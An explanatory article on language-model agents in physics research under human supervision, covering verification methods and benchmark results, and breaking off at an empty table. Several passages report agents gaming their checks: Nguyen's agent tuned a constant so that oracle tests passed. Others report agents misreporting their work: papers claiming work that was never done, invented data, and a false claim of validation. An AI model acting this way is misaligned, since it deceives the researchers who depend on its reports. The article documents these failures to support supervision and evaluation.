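# Language-Model Agents in Fundamental Physics Research under Human Supervision

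## How a supervised research loop works

Much of the daily work in fundamental physics consists of deriving formulas, writing programs to evaluate them and comparing the output with data. Physicists now give some of this work to language-model agents, which are programs that can do algebra, write and run code, and draft papers over many hours. The agents are fast, but their mistakes look much like their correct work, so many physicists use them in a supervised loop. In each cycle, a physicist sets a task, the agent does it, the result is checked, and the physicist decides what comes next.

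### Language models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a program that predicts text in units called tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text.

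A language model does only a fixed amount of computation for each new token, so it can't fit a long derivation into a single step. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that having a model write out its working before it answers helps because later steps can use the intermediate results in the text. Recent "reasoning" models have had extra training on long chains of such working. Their derivations can still be wrong, since a wrong derivation can be likely text, and Halverson warns students that a convincing wrong derivation is worse than none.

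On its own, a language model only produces text. Qi (2026) argues in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* that access to researchers' tools changes the model's role, because it can then do parts of the work instead of describing what should be done. An agent, in this sense, is a language model running in a program that lets it use tools, read and write files, and act over many steps. The model receives a task and outputs either an answer or an action, such as a command to run a script. The program runs the command and adds the output, which may be an error message, to the text. The model continues from there, and this repeats until it produces a finished derivation, plot or draft.

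The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory and rules. Two popular harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Memory needs particular care because a new session starts with no record of the last one, while too much text within a session makes the model less accurate. The usual remedy is a file of notes. In its account of long scientific tasks, Anthropic recommends listing failed approaches in the file too, because later sessions will otherwise try them again.

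Rules can be written instructions or ordinary code. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes both in the framework the group built for its own laboratory. When an agent there proposes an instrument setting outside the range the physicist has approved, a short conventional program rejects it before it reaches the instrument.

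### One turn of the loop

The agent's cycle of action and observation runs inside a slower cycle run by the physicist. In *Agentic AI*, for example, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) used such a cycle to measure thrust in archived data from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's former electron–positron collider. Thrust is a number that describes how closely the particles from a collision cluster along a single line.

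Each turn of the loop begins with a goal, and a useful goal includes a test of success. Detectors blur the thrust distribution, and analysts undo the blur with a statistical procedure called unfolding. Badea and colleagues told the agent what they wanted and that the result would be acceptable only if blurring the corrected distribution again reproduced the raw data within statistical precision. Reed and colleagues go further and have the physicist and the agent write down which physical effects they will neglect and what range the answer should fall in. They do this before any work starts because it is easy to find reasons for a number after seeing it.

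The next step is decomposition, or splitting a research problem into smaller tasks whose results somebody can inspect one by one. For thrust, the tasks include selecting the collisions, unfolding, estimating the uncertainties and comparing with earlier measurements. Reed and colleagues put more checkpoints where the risk is greater and have the agent check between steps wherever an error would compound.

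The agent then derives the formula or writes and runs the code. Models sometimes invent numbers, so Reed and colleagues require every numerical claim to trace to code that actually ran.

The result then needs critique, a search for errors by a person, another model or the same model in a new role. Reed and colleagues give this job to a fresh agent that has not seen the first agent's reasoning. This helps because models are poor judges of their own arguments, and a fluent justification can sway a reviewer. Using a different model for the review helps further, since two models are less likely to miss the same errors.

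A critic model's verdict still depends on a model's judgement. External validation is a check whose outcome does not depend on the judgement of the model that did the work, such as the re-blurring test. Badea and colleagues also compared the number of collisions that remained after each stage of selection with the numbers ALEPH had published years before.

Finally, the physicist decides whether to accept the result, send it back or change the approach. Badea and colleagues reserved for themselves decisions such as which collisions to select, which unfolding settings to use, how to combine uncertainties and how to interpret the result. The agent could not treat any of these decisions as settled until a physicist had approved it.

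A turn can take minutes or days. Reed and colleagues also run what they call campaigns, in which an agent proposes, tests and revises solutions for hours with little or no intervention. The physicist chooses the goal and a scoring program that the agent cannot alter before the campaign starts, and judges the results when they come back.

### Three roles for an agent

*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes roles that differ roughly in how often the physicist steps in. The white paper is a response by American particle theorists to the Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI.

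A supervised research assistant does non-trivial work in close contact with people who guide it, give it feedback and verify its output. The white paper's examples include new formulas for the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.

An autonomous scientific assistant applies established methods to tasks that are complex but predictable. It might run the same calculation across a family of proposed new particles to find which ones existing searches exclude, or manage a large set of simulations. These tasks require little new insight, so the agent can work alone for longer.

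Fleming and colleagues treat autonomous scientists, working alone or in swarms, as a possibility to investigate. Such systems would work on non-trivial research problems and, at the extreme, generate their own hypotheses. They suggest formal theory, the most mathematical part of physics, as a natural testing ground because researchers can generate and validate data there without physical experiments.

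The same model in the same harness could fill any of these roles. The roles differ in who notices that something has gone wrong, and how late.

### Checks from outside the model

Physics is fairly rich in external checks. *Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks (2026)* puts the general rule as a demand that an AI system's output keep meeting "independent structure". The main kinds are these:

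- Units: a formula for an energy must come out in units of energy, so an answer in joules per metre is wrong however good the argument for it.
- Symmetries: turning the whole apparatus to face another way, with everything that acts on it, cannot change how fast a nucleus decays.
- Known limits: Einstein's formula for kinetic energy must reduce to Newton's at low speed.
- An independent derivation: after one OpenAI model had conjectured a formula for gluon scattering, a separate run derived the same formula, as Anthropic (2026) reported.
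- An existing program: Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, had an agent write new cosmology code and compared each function with the output of CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation. An automatic comparison with trusted values like this is an oracle test.
- Simulated data: analysts hide a signal of known size in artificial data and see whether the analysis recovers it.
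- Experiment: when an agent in Reed and colleagues' laboratory detected hydrogen in a water sample, it switched off the process that amplifies the signal and confirmed that the detection depended on it.

These checks differ considerably in strength. Checking units and symmetries takes almost no effort, but it can only rule answers out. A missing factor of two, for example, passes a units check because it has no units. The gluon derivation is less independent than it sounds, because two runs of related models may share a mistake. The formula also satisfied a recursion relation, a standard rule for building large scattering formulas out of smaller ones, and this is stronger evidence. An existing program can settle a question only if somebody has already solved that problem or a similar one.

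Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) write in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that simulation lets physicists test an entire analysis under precisely known conditions, but that a simulation which misdescribes the detector will pass its errors on to everything built with it. Putting a known signal through the real apparatus partly addresses this problem. Reed and colleagues' agent fed in a radio tone of about 0.9 megahertz and recovered its frequency to within 0.04 hertz.

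### Why a proof checker seldom settles a physics result

Mathematicians can check their work more rigorously with a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or a model writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks that each conclusion follows from what came before. It then hardly matters who or what wrote the proof, and an agent can try thousands of wrong ideas without doing harm. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) accepts it as correct, although a human reader would struggle to review its 13 million lines.

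Most physics results have no comparable check. Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. A proof assistant can check only the first. In their simple example, Lean can confirm that a particle with positive mass has kinetic energy of zero or more, given the formula ½*mv*², but it cannot confirm that the particle is moving slowly enough for the formula to apply. *AxQM (2026)*, a benchmark for machine-checked proofs in quantum mechanics, states more generally that a proof assistant cannot check the modelling step, even in principle. It also lists ways in which a formal proof can pass the check but mean little, such as when its writer has included the conclusion in a definition.

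Physics papers also leave conventions unstated and introduce approximations without saying exactly when they hold, so anyone formalising an argument must first reconstruct it. In an essay published by Anthropic, the particle theorist Matthew Schwartz describes theoretical physics as less about finding formal proofs than about intuition and choosing the right approximations. Data analysis is even harder to check with Lean. Its conclusions are probabilistic, and Grosso and colleagues note that they can often be judged only in hindsight.

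There are exceptions. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to formalize a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with two Higgs fields instead of one, expecting a routine exercise. Lean exposed an error in the paper's main theorem, which fails in a borderline case. The theorem suited a proof assistant because it was a purely mathematical claim about an explicit formula. Another exception is the search for exact solutions in supergravity, a family of theories that extend Einstein's theory of gravity. In *SolutionsX (2026)*, the model chooses what to try, and a computer-algebra program determines whether the equations hold.

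Krippendorf and colleagues expect software to check more of the mathematics in physics papers, because agents are making formal proofs much easier to write and physicists could learn to state the error bounds on their approximations. The choice of physical model would still need a physicist's judgement and, in the end, evidence from nature.

### How errors add up

Without a proof checker, small errors can go undetected and accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each step of a 100-step calculation right 99% of the time, and that errors on different steps are independent. The chance that it gets all 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

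A check that catches and repairs nine errors in ten lowers the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% and raises the chance of a correct result to 90%. But if half the errors are of a kind that the check cannot detect, these stay at 0.5% per step. A tenth of the detectable half also survives, which adds 0.05%. The total is then 0.55% per step, and the chance of a correct result is only 58%.

| Illustration: 100 steps, independent errors | Errors left per step | Chance the whole is right |
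|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 37% |
| Check repairs nine errors in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| Same check, but half the errors are undetectable | 0.55% | 58% |

Making the same check stricter hardly helps. Even if it caught every error it could detect, the figure would rise only to 61%. Adding a different kind of check that caught nine in ten of the errors the first cannot detect would bring the figure back to 90%.

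Real errors are correlated. An agent that adopts a wrong sign convention early may spoil a dozen later steps. At the same average error rate, correlated errors leave more attempts entirely correct than independent errors would, but they make the faulty attempts harder to recognise because the wrong steps are consistent with one another.

A check is most likely to miss an error when it relies on the same wrong assumption as the result it tests, a problem called circular self-verification. For example, if an agent misremembers a convention and then writes its own tests using the misremembered version, the tests will pass.

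An outside reference does not always prevent it. At one point the agent in Nguyen's project adjusted a number until the new code matched CLASS-PT for one set of cosmological parameters. The code then passed every oracle test, because the tests used those same parameters. But the number had no basis in the theory, and the predictions would have been wrong for any other parameters. Although CLASS-PT was independent of the model, the comparison stopped being independent once the agent used the reference values to tune its answer. To guard against the same problem in data analysis, Grosso and colleagues want agents to do all their tuning on simulated data and use the real data only in the final test.

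## Fifty unpublished theory problems given to agents without help

How closely a physicist needs to supervise an agent depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes on its own. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured this for short theoretical calculations. They gave five agents 50 research-level problems, without hints or a chance to ask questions, and compared the final answers with experts' solutions. The best agent solved 49 of the problems.

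### Where the problems came from

The project began when Suvrat Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, tested a model on a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Raju and his colleagues then asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess, and impossible to look up. The group excluded important open problems and advised anyone who had solved one to publish the solution instead.

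Some contributors sent results from their notes, but more often they changed the parameters of a calculation from a recent paper. They could then reuse their own code, while anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the method and adapt it. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems and estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical one. The problems range from fluid flow and bacterial viruses to particle scattering and black holes. The group kept problems that agents could solve because it wanted a sample of real work, not a set chosen to be hard for agents.

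As far as the group knew, none of the answers was public when the agents ran. The answers could still have leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

Automatic grading works best with numbers, because a formula has many equivalent forms and a language model can misjudge whether two of them agree. The organisers therefore added numerical values to the questions. For example, one contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical light particles, turn into photons by scattering off electrons in a solid. The organisers specified how the solid responds, the speed of the axions and two possible masses, and asked for two numbers. After the runs, they noticed that two questions had left a convention open, and they accepted the agents' choices.

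### Scores with and without web search

Each agent attempted all fifty problems on two tracks. On the "realistic" track it could search the web and run code. On the "isolated" track it could run code but had no internet access. Most problems had an eight-hour time limit, and none had a cost limit.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost of all 50 with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) in Codex | 49 | 46 | $116 |
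| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) in Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) in Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $312 at standard rates |

Astra cost about $2.33 per problem. It processed 37 million tokens on the realistic track, while DeepSeek processed over a billion and solved 27 problems.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per track, and another run would give somewhat different scores. If the 50 problems are a random sample of similar ones, 49 correct answers are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Astra's three-problem lead over Opus could therefore be chance, but its lead over the other three agents is much too large to be explained by luck.

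GLM scored higher without the web almost entirely because of a single sign error it made on the realistic track. Four of the problems form a chain in which the agent builds a program step by step and finally computes the electronic structure of a crystal of magnesium and boron. GLM made the error early in this chain and failed all four problems, but it solved them all on the isolated track. Without the chain, it would have scored 21 on the realistic track and 22 on the isolated one.

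Opus did as well offline as online, and Astra, Gemini and DeepSeek did only slightly worse, which is surprising because many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. One problem uses notation that makes no sense without a 2016 paper on black holes, yet Astra and Opus both solved it offline. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. The scores therefore reflect recall as well as derivation, and are a less reliable guide to how the models would do on problems unlike any in published papers.

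### A black-hole problem in four steps

One problem asks for the Page time of a black string, a black hole stretched out along an extra direction. The Page time is when a certain entropy stops growing. In the models the problem draws on, physicists compute this entropy from the area of a minimal surface, the smallest surface with given edges. One kind of minimal surface passes through the black string's horizon and grows with time. Another ends on a brane, a sheet that bounds the space, and has a constant area. The smaller of the two areas gives the entropy, so the Page time comes when the growing area reaches the constant one. The problem specifies a four-dimensional spacetime, two branes at an angle of π/10 from the vertical, and a temperature of 1/(2π).

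Chandra and colleagues expected a solution to take four steps:

1. Find an earlier paper, which Raju had co-written, that solves a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Rewrite its equations for four dimensions.
3. Solve them numerically. The equations are singular at both ends of the range, so an ordinary solver fails there. The remedy is to approximate the solution by a series near each end and then "shoot" from one end to the other, which means guessing an unknown starting value, integrating across, and adjusting the guess until the solution meets the condition at the far end.
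4. Compare the areas and read off the time.

Raju needed about a day, even with the original calculation to work from. The group estimates that before modern agents existed, other experts would have needed several days, and that only a few had the right background.

Astra and Opus solved the problem on both tracks, and the three weaker agents, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek, failed on both. With web access, Gemini and GLM used the earlier paper's formulas unchanged, although these hold only in five dimensions. Offline, all three calculated the lengths of curves, which would have been right in three dimensions, instead of the areas of surfaces. DeepSeek processed 152 million tokens on its failed attempt with web access, while Astra solved the problem with about half a million.

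Opus made a similar mistake on a fluid problem, copying the starting conditions from a related paper although the prompt gave different ones. It didn't make this mistake when it had no web access. A supervisor could catch such errors by asking which assumptions the agent took from the source. Chandra and colleagues believe such feedback would substantially raise even the weakest agents' scores, but they didn't test it.

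### One failure, and several wrong solutions

The problem that Astra missed with web access showed a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it, with at most five terms, round coefficients and no derivative above first order. The intended equation was

*f*′(*t*) = *D*^(1/5) *f*(*t*) − 5 *D*^(1/3) *f*(*t*) + 500 *f*(*t* − 1) + 550.

Here *D*^(1/5) and *D*^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which extend differentiation to orders that are not whole numbers, and *f*(*t* − 1) is the function's value one unit of time earlier. Few people would expect either kind of term from the words "differential equation", and Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem may seem unfair. They kept it because researchers sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions to explain data. They would have accepted any equation whose curve fitted well by eye, but no agent found one. In a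 separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional and delayed terms but did not search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients.

Kagan-Kans reports that Astra's score was initially lower, at nearly 90%. The group then showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, but Astra pointed to errors in the solutions. The experts rechecked and corrected their work, and Astra's answer turned out to be right in each case. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin admitted that one of the faulty solutions was his. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, calls this episode the most remarkable part of the project.

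The rise from nearly 90% to 98% implies that about five of the 50 expert solutions were wrong. An agent that deferred to them would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The recheck covered only Astra's apparent failures, so it could only raise Astra's score and would have missed any mistake Astra shared with an expert. Such a shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a number with several digits, unless both relied on the same faulty paper.

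### Wrong answer keys in other physics tests

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. The group, based mainly at Yale, wanted to know why models that physicists found useful did so badly on standard tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before Astra, had scored only 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges.

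Ansari and colleagues collected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol that the benchmarks' own graders had rejected on four of the six benchmarks they studied, a total of 250 out of 502 answers. Physics PhD students then decided what had gone wrong in each case. They attributed 143 rejections to a flawed question or reference solution, 95 to a grader that failed to recognise a correct answer, and only 12, or about 5%, to real errors by the model.

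Some of the faults were elementary. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference solution was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. In another question the reference solution was −√2 for a ratio of two terms of the form 1 − cos *θ*. Neither term can be negative, so the ratio can't be either. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

For CritPt and a condensed-matter theory benchmark, specialists reviewed the questions and repaired the faulty ones where they could. A typical repair was to state a convention without which the answer was uncertain by a factor of four. The specialists found seven more model errors, bringing the total to 19 among 308 error cases across all six benchmarks. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy per attempt before and after the corrections.

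| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced exercises) | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics part | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed-matter theory) | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt (research-level challenges) | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The two columns cover slightly different questions because the group dropped every flawed question from the first four benchmarks and, from the others, those it could not repair. This matters less than it might seem, because on the 56 CritPt challenges the group reviewed, the model scored 82.6% with the original wording when graded against the reviewers' own solutions.

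The classification of errors is less certain. The students saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them, and two reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 cases they both examined. Most of these disagreements were about whether the fault lay in the question or the grader. Only 22 were about whether the model was wrong. Even if the model erred in all 22, real errors would make up at most 34 of the 250 rejections.

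The 5% is also not the model's error rate. On two of the benchmarks, a question was reviewed only after several failed attempts, so the review missed occasional slips. On Humanity's Last Exam, about one attempt in five was still wrong after the corrections. Ansari and colleagues found that, on the questions the model kept missing, it sometimes answered a related question, overlooked a special case that the wording allowed, or used a correct published result where it did not apply. Gemini and GLM made this last mistake with the five-dimensional formulas.

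### The case for physics-specific training

Both studies weaken an argument that Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) make in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, a position paper first released in 2025. The paper lists weaknesses such as cascading algebra errors, mixed units, and formulas applied without checking that they are valid. Lu and colleagues argue that better prompting cannot fix these, and that useful agents will need training on physics reasoning and tools that check results against physical principles.

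Astra scored 49 out of 50 in an ordinary consumer harness with one prompt per problem, so calculations of this kind do not require special physics tools. They may still require special training, since OpenAI may have trained Astra on physics problems. The paper's account of typical errors still applies to weaker agents, which use formulas outside the range where they are valid, but its remedy has held up less well. Lu and colleagues also warned that questions with a single definite answer leave out most of what researchers do, and a high score on such questions cannot refute that.

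### The argument from problem choice

Chandra and colleagues agree with that warning and conclude that physics still needs human experts. Before there is an answer to check, a theorist must have a theory of some part of the world, find a question worth asking of it, and turn that question into something that can be calculated. In TheoPhysEval, the contributors had done all this work before an agent saw the problem.

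In *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), John Sous, one of the leaders of the Yale study, makes a similar point with two historical examples in which the breakthrough lay in deciding what to calculate. Robert Laughlin explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which vast numbers of electrons interact strongly, without attempting the full calculation, which no computer could have done. He guessed a formula for the electrons' joint quantum state that had the right symmetry and limits. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher, working on phase transitions, solved the problem in 4 − *ε* dimensions, treating *ε* as small, and then set *ε* to 1 to reach the three dimensions of ordinary space.

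All this shows that skill at calculation does not guarantee skill at research. It does not show that agents lack the other skills. For that, Chandra and colleagues rely on two observations. When a problem proves too hard, they write, current agents are not good at switching to a simpler one that is equally interesting. Agents also lack physicists' "taste" in problems, and when asked for new ones they dwell on details that a person might find dull. (Lu and colleagues use the same word for something narrower, a preference for simple and insightful solutions over brute force.)

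Chandra and colleagues say that these observations come from experience and conversations, that they cannot quantify them, and that other researchers may have found otherwise. Researchers could at least test the claim about taste by having experts rate proposed problems without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them. The ratings would be noisy, since physicists do not fully agree on what is interesting.

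Ansari and colleagues provide some firmer evidence that agents struggle with research. They tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of harness that had succeeded in mathematics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. People had already chosen the problems, so the agents' choice of problems cannot explain the failures, although the agents may have chosen poor methods.

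Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second TheoPhysEval, because agents have reached the ceiling on well-defined calculations and open research can't be made into an evaluation. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) did evaluate agents on open research. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied a paper, a direction for further work and a list of conditions that a follow-up paper had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields including plasma physics and quantum computing, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. This is a demanding standard, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

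Here too, people had chosen the direction. The agents failed at carrying out a longer project and reporting it truthfully. TheoPhysEval could not test this ability because its problems are short and it grades final answers. FrontierPhysics, a set of 56 complete research projects, tests it within physics.

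## Fifty-six research projects attempted from start to finish

Agents that solve nearly every short theory problem still fail most research projects they attempt from start to finish. In *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 22 models attempted 56 projects that each began with a short brief and ended with a manuscript. The most successful model, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 27.4% of its attempts.

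Forty-two physicists wrote the tasks from their own research. The subjects include dark energy, neutron stars and cosmic neutrinos, but much of the set lies outside fundamental physics, with tasks on ion traps, batteries and soldering circuit boards. 网易's Chinese-language article on the benchmark, *AI物理学家，离及格线还有多远* (2026), reports that the results behind 18 of the tasks have appeared in journals, four of them in *Nature*.

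The prompt resembles the first instructions a supervisor might give a new student. It includes a question, the background, data or a simulated apparatus, and a list of what to hand in. The agent has to find the relevant papers, plan the work, carry it out, and deliver a file of numerical results and a manuscript. It has ten hours and cannot ask anyone for help. Each agent made three complete attempts, or rollouts, at every task, for a total of 168 per agent.

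### Finding a critical point

In one task, the agent has to find the critical detuning at which a row of strontium atoms goes from a disordered state to one in which excited and unexcited atoms alternate. The detuning is the difference between the laser's frequency and the one the atoms naturally absorb. The laser can excite an atom to a Rydberg state, in which one electron is very far from the nucleus and the atom interacts strongly with its neighbours. If the interaction is strong enough, an excited atom keeps the atoms beside it from becoming excited too, an effect called the Rydberg blockade.

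The simulated apparatus holds at most three atoms, but the transition is sharp only in a very long chain. The agent therefore has to measure how the atoms interact, build a model from the measurements, simulate chains of up to about 30 atoms, and extrapolate. It follows a quantity called σ_mid, which measures how much the two middle atoms differ in excitation. The brief leaves four questions open:

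1. How does σ_mid depend on the length of the chain? The transition is of the same type as the one in the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. At the critical detuning, σ_mid therefore shrinks roughly as *L*^(−1/8), where *L* is the length.
2. How can short chains reveal the critical point? If the agent multiplies σ_mid by the right factor, the result at the critical detuning is the same for every length, so the curves for different lengths cross there. The obvious factor is *L*^(1/8), but it ignores the ends of the chain. The correct one is [sin(π/(*L* + 2))]^(−1/8). Between lengths 7 and 11 the correct factor grows by 4.6% and the obvious one by 5.8%, which is enough to move the crossing. The crossings also drift with length, and a straight-line extrapolation is not accurate enough.
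3. Which equations describe the chain? The usual simplified model forbids two neighbours from being excited together. Here the interaction is too weak for that, so the model needs a second-order correction.
4. Which earlier papers support these choices? The agent has to find at least three suitable ones and use them correctly.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed this task three times. It took more measurements than a real apparatus would allow, skipped the calibration, mishandled the effect of the chain's ends and used the literature poorly.

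It also missed a hint in the brief, which mentions in passing that the chain is in the blockade regime. The author meant the agent to simplify its equations accordingly, or to discard measurements in which two neighbours were both excited. 网易 comments that an experienced experimentalist would see this at once, but the reviewers who went through Astra's attempts called the assumption unclear in their notes. They also criticised a rigid test that looked for particular section words in the manuscript.

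### How the grading works

The grading has three layers. First, ordinary programs compare the agent's numbers with reference values that the agent has not seen. For the Rydberg task, these programs check the critical detuning, the exponent 1/8, the ratio of the two rescaling factors, and σ_mid for chains of 21 and 27 atoms. In some other tasks, they run the agent's code on hidden cases. A rollout fails if it fails any one of these tests.

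Next, a reviewer agent (GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex) reads the manuscript, the code and the record of the research agent's actions. It applies blocking criteria written by the physicist who set the task, such as whether the research agent invented data and whether it understood the basics of Rydberg experiments. Again, failing a single criterion is enough to fail the review.

Finally, the reviewer agent gives zero to two marks on each of several criteria of quality, which the physicist has weighted from one to ten. The score of a rollout is

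*S* = *V* × *B* × (Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ) / (2 Σ *w*ᵢ).

Here *V* is 1 if the rollout passes every numerical test and 0 otherwise, and *B* is the same for the blocking criteria. The mark on criterion *i* is *m*ᵢ and its weight is *w*ᵢ. In the Rydberg task, model construction and extrapolation quality each have a weight of 8, literature synthesis has a weight of 5, and choice of sources has a weight of 2. On these four criteria alone, an agent with one mark for extrapolation and full marks elsewhere would score 38/46, or 83%. It would score zero if its critical detuning were outside the tolerance.

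### Results

The table gives the main results for some of the agents. "Overall" means that a rollout passed both the numerical tests and the blocking criteria.

| Agent | Numerical tests | Overall | Tasks passed at least once in three | Mean cost per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 44.6% | $26.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 39.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% | $26.91 |
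| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 30.4% | $5.33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 21.4% | $32.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% | 17.9% | $56.77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | $8.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 19.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% | $10.35 |

Opus passed the numerical tests in 77 rollouts but failed a blocking criterion in 31 of those, so it passed overall in 46. Gemini 4 Argon passed the numerical tests but failed a blocking criterion in 39 of 53 rollouts.

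Repeated attempts helped Opus considerably. In three attempts at each of the 56 tasks, it passed 25 at least once, but only eight every time and 12 exactly once. A physicist who ran it three times would benefit only if they could tell which attempt had succeeded. Astra at maximum effort was more consistent, passing nine tasks every time and 17 at least once.

These figures are rough because the benchmark has only 56 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from about 18% to 37%, and its lead over Astra could be due to chance. The improvement between generations is clearer, since Opus 5 passed 9.5% of its rollouts and Opus 5.5 passed nearly three times as many. On 4 December 2026, a month after the benchmark came out, NetEase (网易) still reported 27.4% as the best score.

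### What experts found in 168 attempts

To find out why agents fail, You and colleagues asked the author of each task to read Astra's three rollouts, including the record of its actions. These came from a setting slightly below maximum effort. A team of reviewers then checked the authors' explanations against the records. The graders had failed 143 of the 168 rollouts, and a rollout could have several faults:

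- Weak rigour (48%): the agent did not test its reasoning properly or overlooked special cases.
- Missing intuition (34%): it knew the physics but misjudged what mattered. In the soldering task, for example, it missed that excess solder raises the risk of short circuits.
- Literature (27%): it missed papers that the author considered essential, or failed to use them to support its argument.
- Instructions (26%): it overlooked or misread a requirement. In a task on layered materials, it passed every numerical test but mostly relied on a special symmetry argument where the author had asked for a general method.

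Faulty code and plain physics errors were less common. The reviewers tagged only two rollouts for fabrication and none for trying to cheat the grader.

Several of the lapses in rigour were circular checks. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, Astra kept a wrong sign rule, adjusted other parameters to compensate and claimed to have validated the result, although it had noted the unresolved problem in an appendix. In another task, it checked its results with the same model that had produced them.

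The dark-energy task shows a related weakness. Astra had to measure a preferred distance between galaxies, left over from sound waves in the early universe. Its program returned a precise distance even for data that had no preferred distance. A physicist could have exposed the fault by asking for one run on such data.

The diagnosis may not apply to other agents. The reviewers chose Astra partly because it worked as a single agent, and records involving several subagents are much harder to read.

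### An earlier test with published papers

Earlier in 2026, a group at Peking University tested agents on a narrower task in *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The agents had to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published papers, in fields from plasma physics to the theory of quarks. They received each paper in full, so they did not have to choose a question or a method, but they had to write all the code themselves. Experts had already reproduced each result, confirming that the task was possible.

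Accuracy of the data counted for 60% of the score, correctness of the code for 30%, and completeness and understanding of the method for 5% each. A full reproduction required more than 90% on all four. The group tested GPT-5.3-Codex in two harnesses, and Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Minimax 2.7 and GLM-5 in one harness, with three runs per task. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex harness, averaged 34% overall, with 78% for understanding the method but only 21% for the data. No agent fully reproduced any paper.

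Small errors often ruined a result. In one task, an agent dropped a single factor of *i*, the square root of −1, which made every number in its output invalid. In a nuclear-physics task, an agent replaced the full equations, in which the particles create the field they move in, with those for one particle in a fixed field. The calculated size of the nucleus was reasonably accurate, but individual energy levels were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV.

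Such programs usually ran without an error message, and the agents almost never traced a strange result to its cause. Sometimes they invented data instead. In one simulation of a quantum lattice, the agent made its plots from exponential curves with preset constants, although the instructions forbade this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of such rules over a long session.

The blogger fessus, in *AI Is Bad at Physics*, blamed the result partly on an outdated model, a poor harness and a bare prompt, and wanted to see newer models tested. The same GPT model scored 34% in Codex and 28.5% in OpenCode, so the harness made some difference. Computing limits may also have hurt the results, because some tasks allowed as little as 800 seconds or 2 gigabytes of memory. PRBench's zero is therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which pass the numerical tests on many harder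 projects.

### Why the scores are so much lower than on short problems

Five models took both FrontierPhysics and TheoPhysEval, whose problems are well-posed: each is stated fully enough to have one answer that can be checked.

| Model | TheoPhysEval, with web search | FrontierPhysics, numerical tests | FrontierPhysics, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
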